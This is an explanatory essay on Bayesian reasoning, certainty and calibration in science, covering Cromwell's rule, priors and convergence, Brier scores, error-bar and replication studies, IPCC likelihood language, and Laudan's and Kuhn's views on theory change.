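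The rule is hard to follow strictly. Conditioning on a piece of evidence raises the credence in that evidence to 1, so a physicist who conditioned on the statement that the neutrinos arrived early could never become less confident of it. She does better to condition on the statement that the equipment recorded an early arrival, but that could also be false, because she could have misread the screen. Lewis accepted certainty about what one has learned. Greco finds this hard to defend, because a person can mistakenly become certain of something false. One remedy is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of conditioning, in which the evidence becomes more probable but not certain.

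Infinity causes another difficulty. Suppose a lottery picks one whole number, with every number equally likely. If each number had any positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each must have a probability of zero, even though one of them will win. Lewis wanted to use infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Greco doubts that this works. A doctor can ignore this problem, but it matters for theories about endless series of observations.

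### Being certain and having reason to reconsider

The American philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Cromwell's rule confuses treating a belief as infallible with treating it as incorrigible, a distinction described in *Infallibility and Incorrigibility* (Olsson and Hansson, 2010). Treating a belief as infallible means being as certain of it as possible, so that its falsehood is not a serious possibility, while treating it as incorrigible means ruling out ever giving it up. Levi held that people are certain of everything they fully believe, but that any of these beliefs may later need revising.

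This sounds contradictory only if conditioning is the only way to change one's mind. Suppose a physicist is certain that nothing outruns light and also certain that her clock is right, and then the clock shows that a neutrino has outrun light. She had given this result zero probability, so the formula above gives 0/0, which is undefined. Her beliefs now contradict each other, and she must drop at least one. Levi proposed that she drop the one whose loss sacrifices the least valuable information. If she gives up her belief that the clock is right, she loses very little, whereas if she gives up relativity, she loses much of physics. She can then assign credences to what she no longer takes for granted and go back to conditioning. Levi also allowed people to reopen a settled belief when no contradiction has arisen, so that they can fairly consider a promising theory that the belief excludes.

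It is less clear why someone should suspend a belief to give a rival theory a fair hearing. If she is certain that the rival is false, she must expect the hearing only to waste her time or lead her into error. *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible* (Levi, 2016) responds by amending William James's advice to seek truth and avoid error, so that inquirers should instead seek information and avoid error. On this view, suspending a belief carries no immediate risk of error because it adds no false belief, and she need not yet consider what she may come to believe later. That seems short-sighted, because people can often foresee what a step is likely to lead them to believe.

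Levi offered his view as an alternative to that of Charles Peirce, the nineteenth-century founder of pragmatism. He took Peirce to hold that people can never be entirely certain of anything. Misak (2022), in *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, argues that Levi's criticisms do not apply to Peirce's actual views and that the two agree on the fundamentals. Like Levi, Peirce thought that inquiry starts from beliefs nobody really doubts, and that it takes a real reason to unsettle them.

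Levi's account describes ordinary scientific life rather well. No chemist weighing a sample reserves any credence for the possibility that atoms don't exist. If Levi is right, she can be certain that they exist and still be open to revising that belief, depending on what she would do if her measurements stopped making sense. A religious believer can be certain in the same way. People with no doubts about God have sometimes lost their faith after a war or extensive reading, so their certainty was open to revision, even if they would have denied it at the time.

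### Are priors articles of faith?

Every use of Bayes' theorem needs a prior. Often it is the posterior from earlier evidence, as with the neutrinos. But if someone traces her credences back far enough, she reaches a prior that no evidence supports, because she needed it to interpret the first evidence.

The choice of prior probabilities matters a great deal. Suppose penicillin has killed the streptococcus in ten dishes out of ten. Eleven dishes have 2,048 possible sequences of results, and only two begin with ten successes, one ending in success and the other in failure. Someone who gave every sequence equal weight, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, would therefore give the eleventh dish a 1/2 chance of success.

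Laplace instead gave equal weight to every proportion of successes. For eleven dishes, each possible number of successes, from none to eleven, then has a probability of 1/12. Only one sequence has eleven successes, so its probability is 1/12. The 1/12 for ten successes is split equally among eleven sequences, one for each place the failure can come, so the sequence in which only the last dish fails has a probability of 1/132. After ten successes, another success is therefore eleven times as probable as a failure, and its probability is 11/12. In general, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for another success after s successes in n trials.

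Both people could say they had treated all possibilities alike, but they divided the possibilities differently. Giving every sequence equal weight amounts to having a credence of 1 that the dishes behave like tosses of a fair coin, and no evidence can lower a credence of 1.

Laplace's rule also has a flaw. After ten successes, it makes the next success very likely, but it gives a probability of only about 1 in 91,000 that the next million dishes will all be successes. It gives zero probability to the law that penicillin kills streptococcus in every dish, and no run of successes can change that. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe this as the confirmation problem, which has troubled many attempts to formalize induction. The remedy is to give the law some credence at the start. Someone who gives it 1% and otherwise reasons like Laplace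 will have a credence in the law of 10% after ten successes, about 50% after a hundred and 91% after a thousand.

Rathmanner and Hutter favour a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It gives some credence to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those that need a shorter program. Rathmanner and Hutter think this prior largely solves the problem of formalizing induction. It avoids Laplace's blind spot, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Anyone who doubts that the laws of nature tend to be simple will also see the preference for short programs as one more assumption.

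So the first prior is an assumption that nobody can prove. The need for a prior is also awkward for evidentialism, because evidence supports a conclusion to a particular degree only given some prior. If all consistent priors are equally good, then a man who gives the next dish an even chance of success after a thousand successes is no less confident than his evidence warrants. Some Bayesians accept this, while others hold that his prior is unreasonable even though it is consistent. The second view seems much more plausible, but its defenders disagree about what makes a prior unreasonable. Even so, most priors differ from articles of faith in that the people who hold them expect evidence to change them.

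### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Where people start matters less if evidence eventually overwhelms their priors. The table gives the probability of success on the next trial after an unbroken run of successes. The pessimist starts with the belief Laplace would hold after seeing eight failures.

| Successes so far | Equal weight on every sequence | Laplace | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
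| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Laplace and the pessimist end up with nearly the same credence, while the person in the second column never changes hers. Convergence theorems give conditions under which people will behave like the first two. Belot (2013) surveys several of these theorems in *Bayesian Orgulity*. In the simplest case, each trial has the same few possible outcomes, with fixed but unknown chances, and no trial affects another. A person's credences are then practically guaranteed to close in on the true chances if she began with some credence in every range of values around them, however narrow. The guarantee isn't absolute, because a fair coin could land heads a third of the time for ever, though the chance of that is zero.

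Leaving room for the truth is no longer enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. David Freedman proved in 1963 that someone who does so can still become more and more certain of a falsehood as ordinary data come in. Some priors prevent this, but choosing one takes care.

Evidence also cannot decide between two hypotheses that predict the same observations, whatever prior someone starts with. Belot gives the example of a coin that someone knows only from a list of heads and tails. The list will eventually show which way the coin is biased, but never whether it is a nickel or a dime. Davies's question about where the laws of nature come from may be like this. If one person thinks that God keeps the laws going and another thinks that they simply hold, and both expect the same observations, no experiment will bring their views closer together. Their credences depend on their priors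 or on arguments of another kind. Many theists and atheists do expect different observations, for example about miracles or the amount of suffering, and evidence can change their credences.

The theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. They describe what happens over an endless series of observations, and the credences of a sufficiently extreme pessimist would not come close to Laplace's within her lifetime.

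### Belot's charge

A more general theorem, which the French mathematician Paul Lévy proved in 1937, applies to someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wonders whether the whole sequence has some property. It implies that she must have a credence of 1 that her opinion will converge to the truth. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, stresses that this certainty is the person's own, and that nothing outside her guarantees that her opinion will converge.

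Belot thinks this makes arrogance compulsory. Imagine that a hospital records each year whether it finds resistant bacteria, and a microbiologist wonders whether resistance will one day disappear for good. No finite record can settle this, since resistance could always return. Suppose she is open-minded, in the sense that whatever she has seen so far, some further results would bring her credence to at least one half and others would bring it below. Then some possible sequence of results would keep moving her credence up to at least one half and back below it forever, and she would never make up her mind.

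Belot proves that such sequences are typical, in a sense illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits, of any length, to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can ensure that the sequence has it, whatever the first player does. The second player can always baffle the microbiologist by adding digits on each turn that push her credence above one half and then back down. Yet by Lévy's theorem she must be certain that she will not meet any of these sequences, even though she can see that they exist and that her method fails on them.

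She cannot avoid this problem by changing her prior, because every prior fails on infinitely many sequences. Belot also argues that these cases are unlike far-fetched sceptical scenarios, such as being a brain in a vat, because the digits she sees eventually rule out every false sequence. And forbidding open-mindedness would be odd, since a person may reasonably think that no finite record should settle once and for all whether a chaotic system will start repeating itself.

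Several philosophers have tried to answer him. *Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) points out that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. The lottery on the whole numbers breaks this rule, because each number has a probability of zero but one is certain to win. Elga argues that people who reject the rule are free to doubt that they will converge to the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) shows that the "modest" credences this allows can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which is arguably worse than the arrogance they replace.

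Others deny that Belot's kind of typicality should worry anyone. In his game, the second player can also keep alternating forever between adding enough 1s to bring their proportion above 99% and adding enough 0s to bring it below 1%. So it is typical, in his sense, for frequencies never to settle down. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that his standard therefore defeats itself, because meeting it would require extreme opinions about frequencies before any observation. It proposes that people are modest if their disagreements shrink as they learn the same new facts. This is closer to what scientists want from each other and seems the better reply, but it does not remove the certainty that Belot complained about.

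Zaffora Blando asks how far the problem extends, without trying to settle who is right. She finds that for several natural classes of questions, convergence is typical in Belot's sense too, but that any sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not. Belot's argument is a problem for a microbiologist who asks about the whole future of resistance, but not for a doctor who wants to know how often penicillin works. The microbiologist's certainty that she will reach the right answer would come close to faith, because she would have it before seeing any evidence. But no actual microbiologist has this certainty, because it requires opinions that form a complete set of probabilities over endless sequences, and nobody has such opinions.

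### Explanations nobody has thought of

Conditioning moves credence between hypotheses that someone has already considered. Suppose an astronomer in 1900 has three explanations for the drift in Mercury's orbit: an unseen planet, a cloud of dust, and a small change to Newton's law. She gives each a credence of 1/3. When searches rule out the planet and studies of the moon rule out the change to Newton's law, Bayes' theorem takes her credence in the dust to 1. Her calculations are correct, but she is certain of something false because her three hypotheses don't include the right explanation, which Einstein will not publish until 1915.

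She could have left some credence for "something else", as the physicists did when they thought OPERA probably had an undiscovered fault. They had a rough idea of how often difficult experiments go wrong and what the results look like. Doing this for theories is much harder. Greco observes that nobody can say how probable an observation would be if the truth were a theory nobody has imagined, and without that probability there is no likelihood ratio.

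Error bars do not cover this risk either. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that a possibility outside the model does not widen the error bars, because it is not part of the calculation. OPERA's original uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds covered the faults that the team had thought of, but the actual error was about 54 nanoseconds. Fauriat's other example is a turkey that is most confident of being fed on the morning before the holiday. He says that the turkey could not have predicted its death from anything in its record. That is true of its feeding record, but what happened to the previous year's turkeys would have been relevant evidence.

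*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* goes further, arguing that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory. This would make Cromwell's rule impossible to follow, not just difficult. The convergence theorems apply only if the prior includes the truth, and on the standard view there is no way to revise a prior that seems to have left it out. Greco gives the example of a poker player who works out the chances of the 52 ordinary cards. She gives no credence to her opponent's holding the earl of quills, and she would play worse if she spent time on such possibilities.

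Greco concludes that an open-minded person is ready to change the model when it stops fitting, and that spreading credence over everything is the wrong ideal. If the earl of quills turns up on the table, the player should stop calculating and ask what game she is playing. This resembles Levi's advice to the physicist with contradictory beliefs. Neither Greco nor Levi can say exactly when to stop trusting a model, and Greco calls his own account "frustratingly vague".

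A scientist can therefore calculate correctly and still believe more than her evidence supports, because she has not thought of the right alternative. This happened to the astronomer with her dust cloud. She could have guarded against it by holding back some confidence, but she could not have worked out how much from Bayes' theorem alone. She would also have needed to know how often scientists as sure as she was had turned out to be wrong.

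## Are scientists right as often as their confidence implies?

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated scientist is right about 90% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, and about 60% of the time when she says she is 60% sure. Judging her calibration requires a record of many claims. If she gives a treatment a 90% chance of working and it fails, she may have been overconfident or just unlucky.

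### Scoring a forecaster

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that works for any claims with stated probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a biologist states 90% for each of 100 claims, and 75 of them turn out to be true. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so her score is

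(75 × 0.01 + 25 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.21.

If she had said 75% each time, she would have scored

(75 × 0.0625 + 25 × 0.5625) / 100 = 0.1875.

The difference of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the gap between the 90% she stated and the 75% she got right.

Saying 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it takes no knowledge of any particular claim, only of how often such claims are true. Suppose a colleague sorts the same 100 claims into 60 that he holds at 95%, of which 57 are true, and 40 that he holds at 45%, of which 18 are true. He is calibrated too, but he scores 0.1275 because he can partly tell the true claims from the false ones. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* calls this ability resolution, and explains how the score combines it with calibration and with the uncertainty of the task:

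Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

For the colleague this gives 0.1875 − 0.06 + 0, and for the biologist who said 90% it gives 0.1875 − 0 + 0.0225.

A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing how often it rains. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days and the forecaster picks a method. If the method involves no randomness, some sequence will make it miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on exactly the days when the method gives rain a probability below 50%. But a forecaster who randomises her forecasts can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the sequence.

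In a simple version of the method, she forecasts in whole percentages and keeps a record for each one. Suppose it has rained on more than 50% of the days when she said 50%, and on fewer than 51% of the days when she said 51%. She tosses a weighted coin to choose between these two forecasts. Rain would improve her record at 51% and worsen it at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weighting, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so her errors grow much more slowly than the number of days. If no forecast has a perfect record, she can always find two such neighbours, because a forecast of 0% can never be too high and one of 100% can never be too low.

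She assumes nothing about nature except that the weather doesn't depend on how her coin lands. But she may not learn much. If wet and dry days always alternate, she could be calibrated by saying 50% every day, while a child who noticed the pattern would predict every day correctly. Like Bob, who could pass Alice's tests without being an expert, she shows that a good record on one measure doesn't prove that someone knows anything. A bad record is more informative because it shows that someone's confidence is misplaced.

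### How often do error bars miss?

Physicists state their confidence when they publish error bars. A 98% interval should miss the true value 2% of the time. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published intervals with later, better values. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside the 98% interval. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, between 7% and 57% fell outside, with a median of 14%.

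*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) is a much larger study of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity with each other, so he did not need to know the true value. If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another reports 105 ± 4, the results differ by 5 and their combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so they disagree by one standard uncertainty, or one sigma. The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than two, three and five sigma, and the share expected if errors follow the normal bell curve.

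| Measurements | More than 2 sigma | More than 3 sigma | More than 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Researchers estimate ordinary errors fairly well but badly underestimate how often large ones occur. If errors followed a bell curve, about 32% of pairs of measurements of the same quantity would disagree by more than one sigma. The actual share was between 38% and 47% in medicine and in nuclear and particle physics. In particle physics, disagreements of more than five sigma were roughly 40,000 times as common as the bell curve implies.

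In the comparisons between laboratories, each laboratory measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. They had no reason to hide an odd result, yet they disagreed the most. Bailey also argues that selective publication could not produce so many large errors elsewhere. If errors followed a bell curve, researchers would have to suppress millions of studies for every false five-sigma result they published.

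Many of the large errors had causes that nobody had thought of. Stray current from a local railway disturbed the magnets at CERN's electron collider for five years before anyone suspected it. At the American standards institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive decay. Some of the large errors were plain blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of some water as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true figure was about 31.

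Bailey's figures may make physicists look more reliable than they are, because two measurements can agree and both be wrong. He found that physics measurements made around the same time agree better than those made years apart, which suggests that physicists share methods or are influenced by each other's results. In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 km/s, give or take 4, and other measurements from those years agreed with him. The modern value is about 16 km/s higher, closer to Birge's own 1929 estimate of 299,796 km/s.

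Physicists could be wrong less often if they made their error bars wider, but very wide error bars tell people very little. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) calls this a dilemma of "safety versus precision". Particle physicists have found a partial solution. Because lower thresholds had produced many false alarms, they agreed to announce a discovery only at five sigma, which in theory means a false alarm less than once in a million tries. That rate isn't believable, but the rule may still be a reasonable one. In Bailey's data, 5% of pairs of results in particle physics disagreed by more than 3.7 sigma, so he thinks five sigma is about right for people who want to be wrong less than 5% of the time.

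### Will the study replicate?

In much of medicine and social science, researchers report whether a result is statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A claim supported by a significant result can still be much less than 95% likely to be true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If they detect 80 of the true ones and get false positives on 45 (5%) of the other 900, they will have 125 significant results, and only 64% of those will be right. A reader who is 95% sure of each result is badly overconfident, even if the researchers made no statistical mistakes.

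The largest recent test was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

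This doesn't mean that half of the claims are false. An effect can be real but smaller than the first study suggested, and some shrinkage was likely, because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results. The new study may also differ from the original in a way that matters. For example, Tyner and colleagues ask whether a repeat of a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama should use Obama again or the current president. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions they tried. The shrinking effects are harder to dismiss, and anyone who relied on the original sizes was expecting too much.

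The choice of analysis adds uncertainty that error bars usually leave out. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that another SCORE team gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of the new analyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74% led to the same conclusion and 2% to the opposite one.

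To find out whether scientists are calibrated about published claims, we need to know what probabilities they assign to them. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave participants $50 each to bet on whether well-known psychology experiments would replicate. A contract paid out if the experiment replicated, so its price as a percentage of the payout can be read as the market's probability of replication. These probabilities averaged 70%, but only 57% of the experiments replicated. With 28 experiments, a calibrated market would do this badly about one time in ten. But other researchers pooled earlier markets and found that those had overestimated replication by 14 percentage points, so the optimism is probably real.

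This overconfidence also looks easy to correct. If the bettors had known about the earlier markets and subtracted 14 percentage points, they would have predicted 56%, though the close match is partly luck because there were so few experiments. Scientists' judgements also contain information about which studies will replicate. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked them against 37 replications. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, each of their two methods had about a 76% chance of ranking them correctly. Scientists who can tell good studies from bad but overrate both have decent resolution and poor calibration, and poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution.

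Software has done less well so far. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that SCORE's automated systems could not tell which claims would replicate. In a later public contest run by the Center for Open Science, none of the ten teams in the first round beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, but only eight of 15 did in the third. The replication rate fell from 52% and 55% in the first two rounds to 46% in the third, so teams that had learned from the earlier rounds may have expected too many successes. Forecasters who use a past record to correct their confidence still have to assume that new cases will resemble the old ones.

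### "Very likely" in climate reports

Fischhoff argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) that unless experts state their confidence explicitly, and someone checks it against experience, nobody can tell how much those experts know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, states its confidence more explicitly than most scientific bodies. In its reports, "virtually certain" means a probability of 99–100%, "very likely" means 90–100% and "likely" means 66–100%. The IPCC calls sea level rise over this century virtually certain, which is one of the examples in R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021).

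The IPCC also rates its confidence in findings, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its authors don't always keep this scale separate from the likelihood scale. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". Respondents gave wider ranges when the phrase came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the official ones. 81% of the physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with about half of the social scientists, life scientists and engineers, but only 16 physical scientists answered. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC had not updated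 its framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently.

The IPCC calls a finding "likely" when it puts the probability between 66% and 100%. If the IPCC is well calibrated, up to about a third of these findings could be false, and those errors would not show that it had been overconfident. Critics sometimes infer from the number of "likely" findings that many must be wrong, but a record with no failures would fit the scale equally well. Many of the projections concern the end of the century, and they often depend on the same models, so a shared error could make many of them fail together. By using this scale, the IPCC makes clear that it does not claim certainty about everything, but it will be a long time before anyone can say how well calibrated those projections are.

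### A graveyard of successful theories

Error bars and replications concern particular results, but the history of science raises a harder question about theories. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan published a list of a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. The list includes the ideas that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light waves need a medium, called the ether, to travel through.

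Laudan argued against the "no-miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. If so many false theories succeeded, a theory's success is weak evidence that it is true, and today's theories may well turn out to be false too.

Many defenders of the no-miracles argument reply that some theories on the list were hardly successful. Doctors who bled their patients to balance the fluids, for example, had little success. These defenders count only theories that correctly predicted something new and surprising. But the ether theory passes this test too. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a competition in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment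 and found the spot.

As Fresnel's defenders point out, the prediction came from his mathematics of waves, which physicists have kept, and did not need the ether, which they have dropped. But nobody at the time could have told which part physicists would keep. *Second Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* accepts that a successful prediction shows only that a theory is at least partly true. It concludes that some of our beliefs are completely true, but that we don't know which ones. A physicist in 1850 could reasonably be confident that Fresnel was right about something, but should have been less confident about the ether.

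Laudan's list also can't show how well calibrated scientists are, because it gives twelve failures without the number of successful theories. Twelve failures would matter a great deal out of 15 theories but very little out of 1,000. Laudan guessed that there were about six failures for every success, but he did not count, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. Someone who counts "matter consists of atoms" as one theory will get a very different rate from someone who counts each discovery about a particular atom as a separate theory.

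The philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument depends less on counting. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives to their theories that fitted the evidence just as well, including some that later scientists accepted. The astronomer who settled on a dust cloud to explain Mercury's orbit made this mistake. Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. Charles Darwin thought that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that the parent's body must cause the offspring's features. According to Stanford, he did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If someone as good as Darwin could miss this, today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

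One reply is that there are far more scientists now, so they are less likely to overlook a good alternative. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review discourage research on unorthodox theories. Both points seem right, and it is hard to say which matters more.

But his argument applies mainly to theories that scientists accept by ruling out the alternatives they can think of. These theories are often about things that are hard to observe. We can see that penicillin kills streptococcus without ruling out rival theories of chemistry. Doctors had been using penicillin for about twenty years before biochemists worked out, in 1965, how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls. If that explanation turned out to be wrong, patients would still recover. The history of science is therefore a reason to be less sure of fundamental theories than of the facts they explain.

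### Is a 95% consensus safe?

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers says he thinks that some scientific claims are safe from future revolutions, and that we can identify them without examining the evidence. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim that met these two conditions has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity".

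In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers acknowledges failures such as the astronomers who thought that the sun went round the earth, the scientists who read character from the shape of the skull, and the fierce opponents of continental drift. These cases don't refute his view if the scientific communities were too small, their members were too similar, or too many experts disagreed.

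The ether is a more awkward case. In 1884 Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his time, said that the one thing physicists were sure of was "the reality and substantiality of the luminiferous ether". Vickers can reply that there were few physicists in 1884, mostly European men with similar educations, and that nobody polled them. That is reasonable, but defenders of the criterion could always dismiss an overturned claim by saying that the community was not quite diverse enough. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how large and diverse a community must be, and then look for counterexamples.

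Even a perfect record would not make the next claim certain. If 200 claims have met the conditions and none has been overturned, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 201/202 chance of surviving, or about 99.5%. But this treats the claims as independent, and many of them support one another. Most have also not been tested for long, because few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the twentieth century. By comparison, Newton's theory of gravity lasted more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it.

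Vickers is probably right about most of the claims he wants to protect, such as the claim that the sun is a star. But scientists agree on those claims because they have excellent evidence, often of several independent kinds. If researchers agreed mainly because they had copied each other, as may have happened with the speed of light, the agreement of 95% of them would be much weaker evidence. An outsider who looks only at the consensus cannot easily tell whether it came from good evidence or from copying.

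### Is overconfidence faith?

Someone who is right only 75% of the time when she claims to be 90% sure seems to believe more than her evidence supports, which is one of the things people mean by faith. But whether she does depends on what she knows. The first physicists to publish error bars had no record of past errors to learn from, and may have made reasonable estimates that turned out too narrow. Henrion and Fischhoff's results added that record to the evidence, so a physicist who has read them and still takes a 98% interval at face value can't explain her overconfidence by the lack of a record.

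Physicists don't seem to have fixed the problem since then. Bailey found that measurements of physical constants made after 2000 had large errors at least as often as older ones. But error bars don't always show how confident the experimenters are. They are usually calculated from known sources of error, and Bailey repeats an old observation that other people often believe an experiment more than the experimenters do, in which case the readers are the overconfident ones. Physicists also keep looking for the causes of large errors. In 1996, a German team measured Newton's gravitational constant and got a result 50 sigma from the accepted value. It took eight years to find the cause, a faulty assumption about the equipment.

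Overconfidence also occurs outside science. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty countries. He found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, in much the same ways as the general public, but that the problem seemed treatable. Regular feedback can help. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. The forecasters had a lot of practice and found out the next day whether they had been right.

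People can correct their confidence this way only if they find out whether they were right. A doctor who is 99% sure that penicillin will cure her patient can count how many of her last hundred patients recovered. A physicist who is 99% sure that there are other universes has no record of similar claims to check her confidence against, and neither does a believer who is 99% sure that God exists. Either of them might be right to be so sure, but they can't show it through calibration.

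## Do scientists change their minds when the evidence changes?

Finding out that a belief is wrong does little good unless people then give it up. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists seldom abandon a major theory just because some evidence counts against it, and that the first people to adopt its replacement must do so "on faith".

### What Kuhn meant by faith

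Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, used the word "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that scientists in a field learn from their teachers. Most research takes the paradigm for granted. When a result conflicts with it, scientists usually treat the result as a puzzle to solve later, and they look for an alternative only when important puzzles pile up. Even then, according to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, they don't reject one paradigm until they have another to accept. For example, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, even though it couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit, until Einstein offered a better one.

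A new paradigm has usually solved few problems when it first appears. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun, his system predicted the positions of the planets no better than the old one did. It also implied that the stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but astronomers could not detect any shift until the 1830s. Galileo's discovery that Venus has phases like the moon's, which was strong evidence against the old system, came more than sixty years after Copernicus's book. An astronomer who sided with Copernicus in 1550 was therefore relying on successes that had not happened yet. Kuhn thought something had to attract these first supporters, though it might be only a feeling that the theory was beautiful. He thought whole fields converted because the early supporters developed the theory until it yielded arguments that convinced their more hard-headed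 colleagues.

Kuhn also thought that each side in such a dispute argues from its own paradigm. These arguments can be very persuasive, but Kuhn denied that they could compel people "who refuse to step into the circle". In Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 essay collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos complained that this view made scientific revolutions "a matter for mob psychology".

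Kuhn replied that scientists on both sides share standards for judging theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives his later list of five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He called them values rather than rules because people who share them can still disagree about how to apply them. For example, in the eighteenth century, the theory that burning things combine with oxygen explained the changes in their weight, which the phlogiston theory did not, but the phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than their ores, which the oxygen theory did not. Chemists had no formula for deciding which success mattered more, so they had to use their judgement, but they were still judging evidence.

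Kuhn's remark about faith also blurs the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, a distinction Laudan emphasized in 1977. An oil company may drill a well that it thinks has only a 10% chance of success, because a success would pay for many failures. Similarly, an astronomer in 1550 could have given Copernicus's theory a credence of 0.2 and still have spent his career on it. He would have been looking for more evidence without believing anything beyond the evidence he had. Erasmus Reinhold, a German astronomer, did calculate tables of the planets' positions from Copernicus's work without accepting that the earth moves. So the decision to work on a new theory doesn't require believing more than the evidence supports. Perhaps few people will give decades to an idea they think is probably false. If so, many early converts do believe more than they should, but only because enthusiasm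 keeps them working.

### Does science advance by funerals?

Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents change their minds. Kuhn also quoted Darwin, who did not expect to persuade experienced naturalists and looked to younger ones instead.

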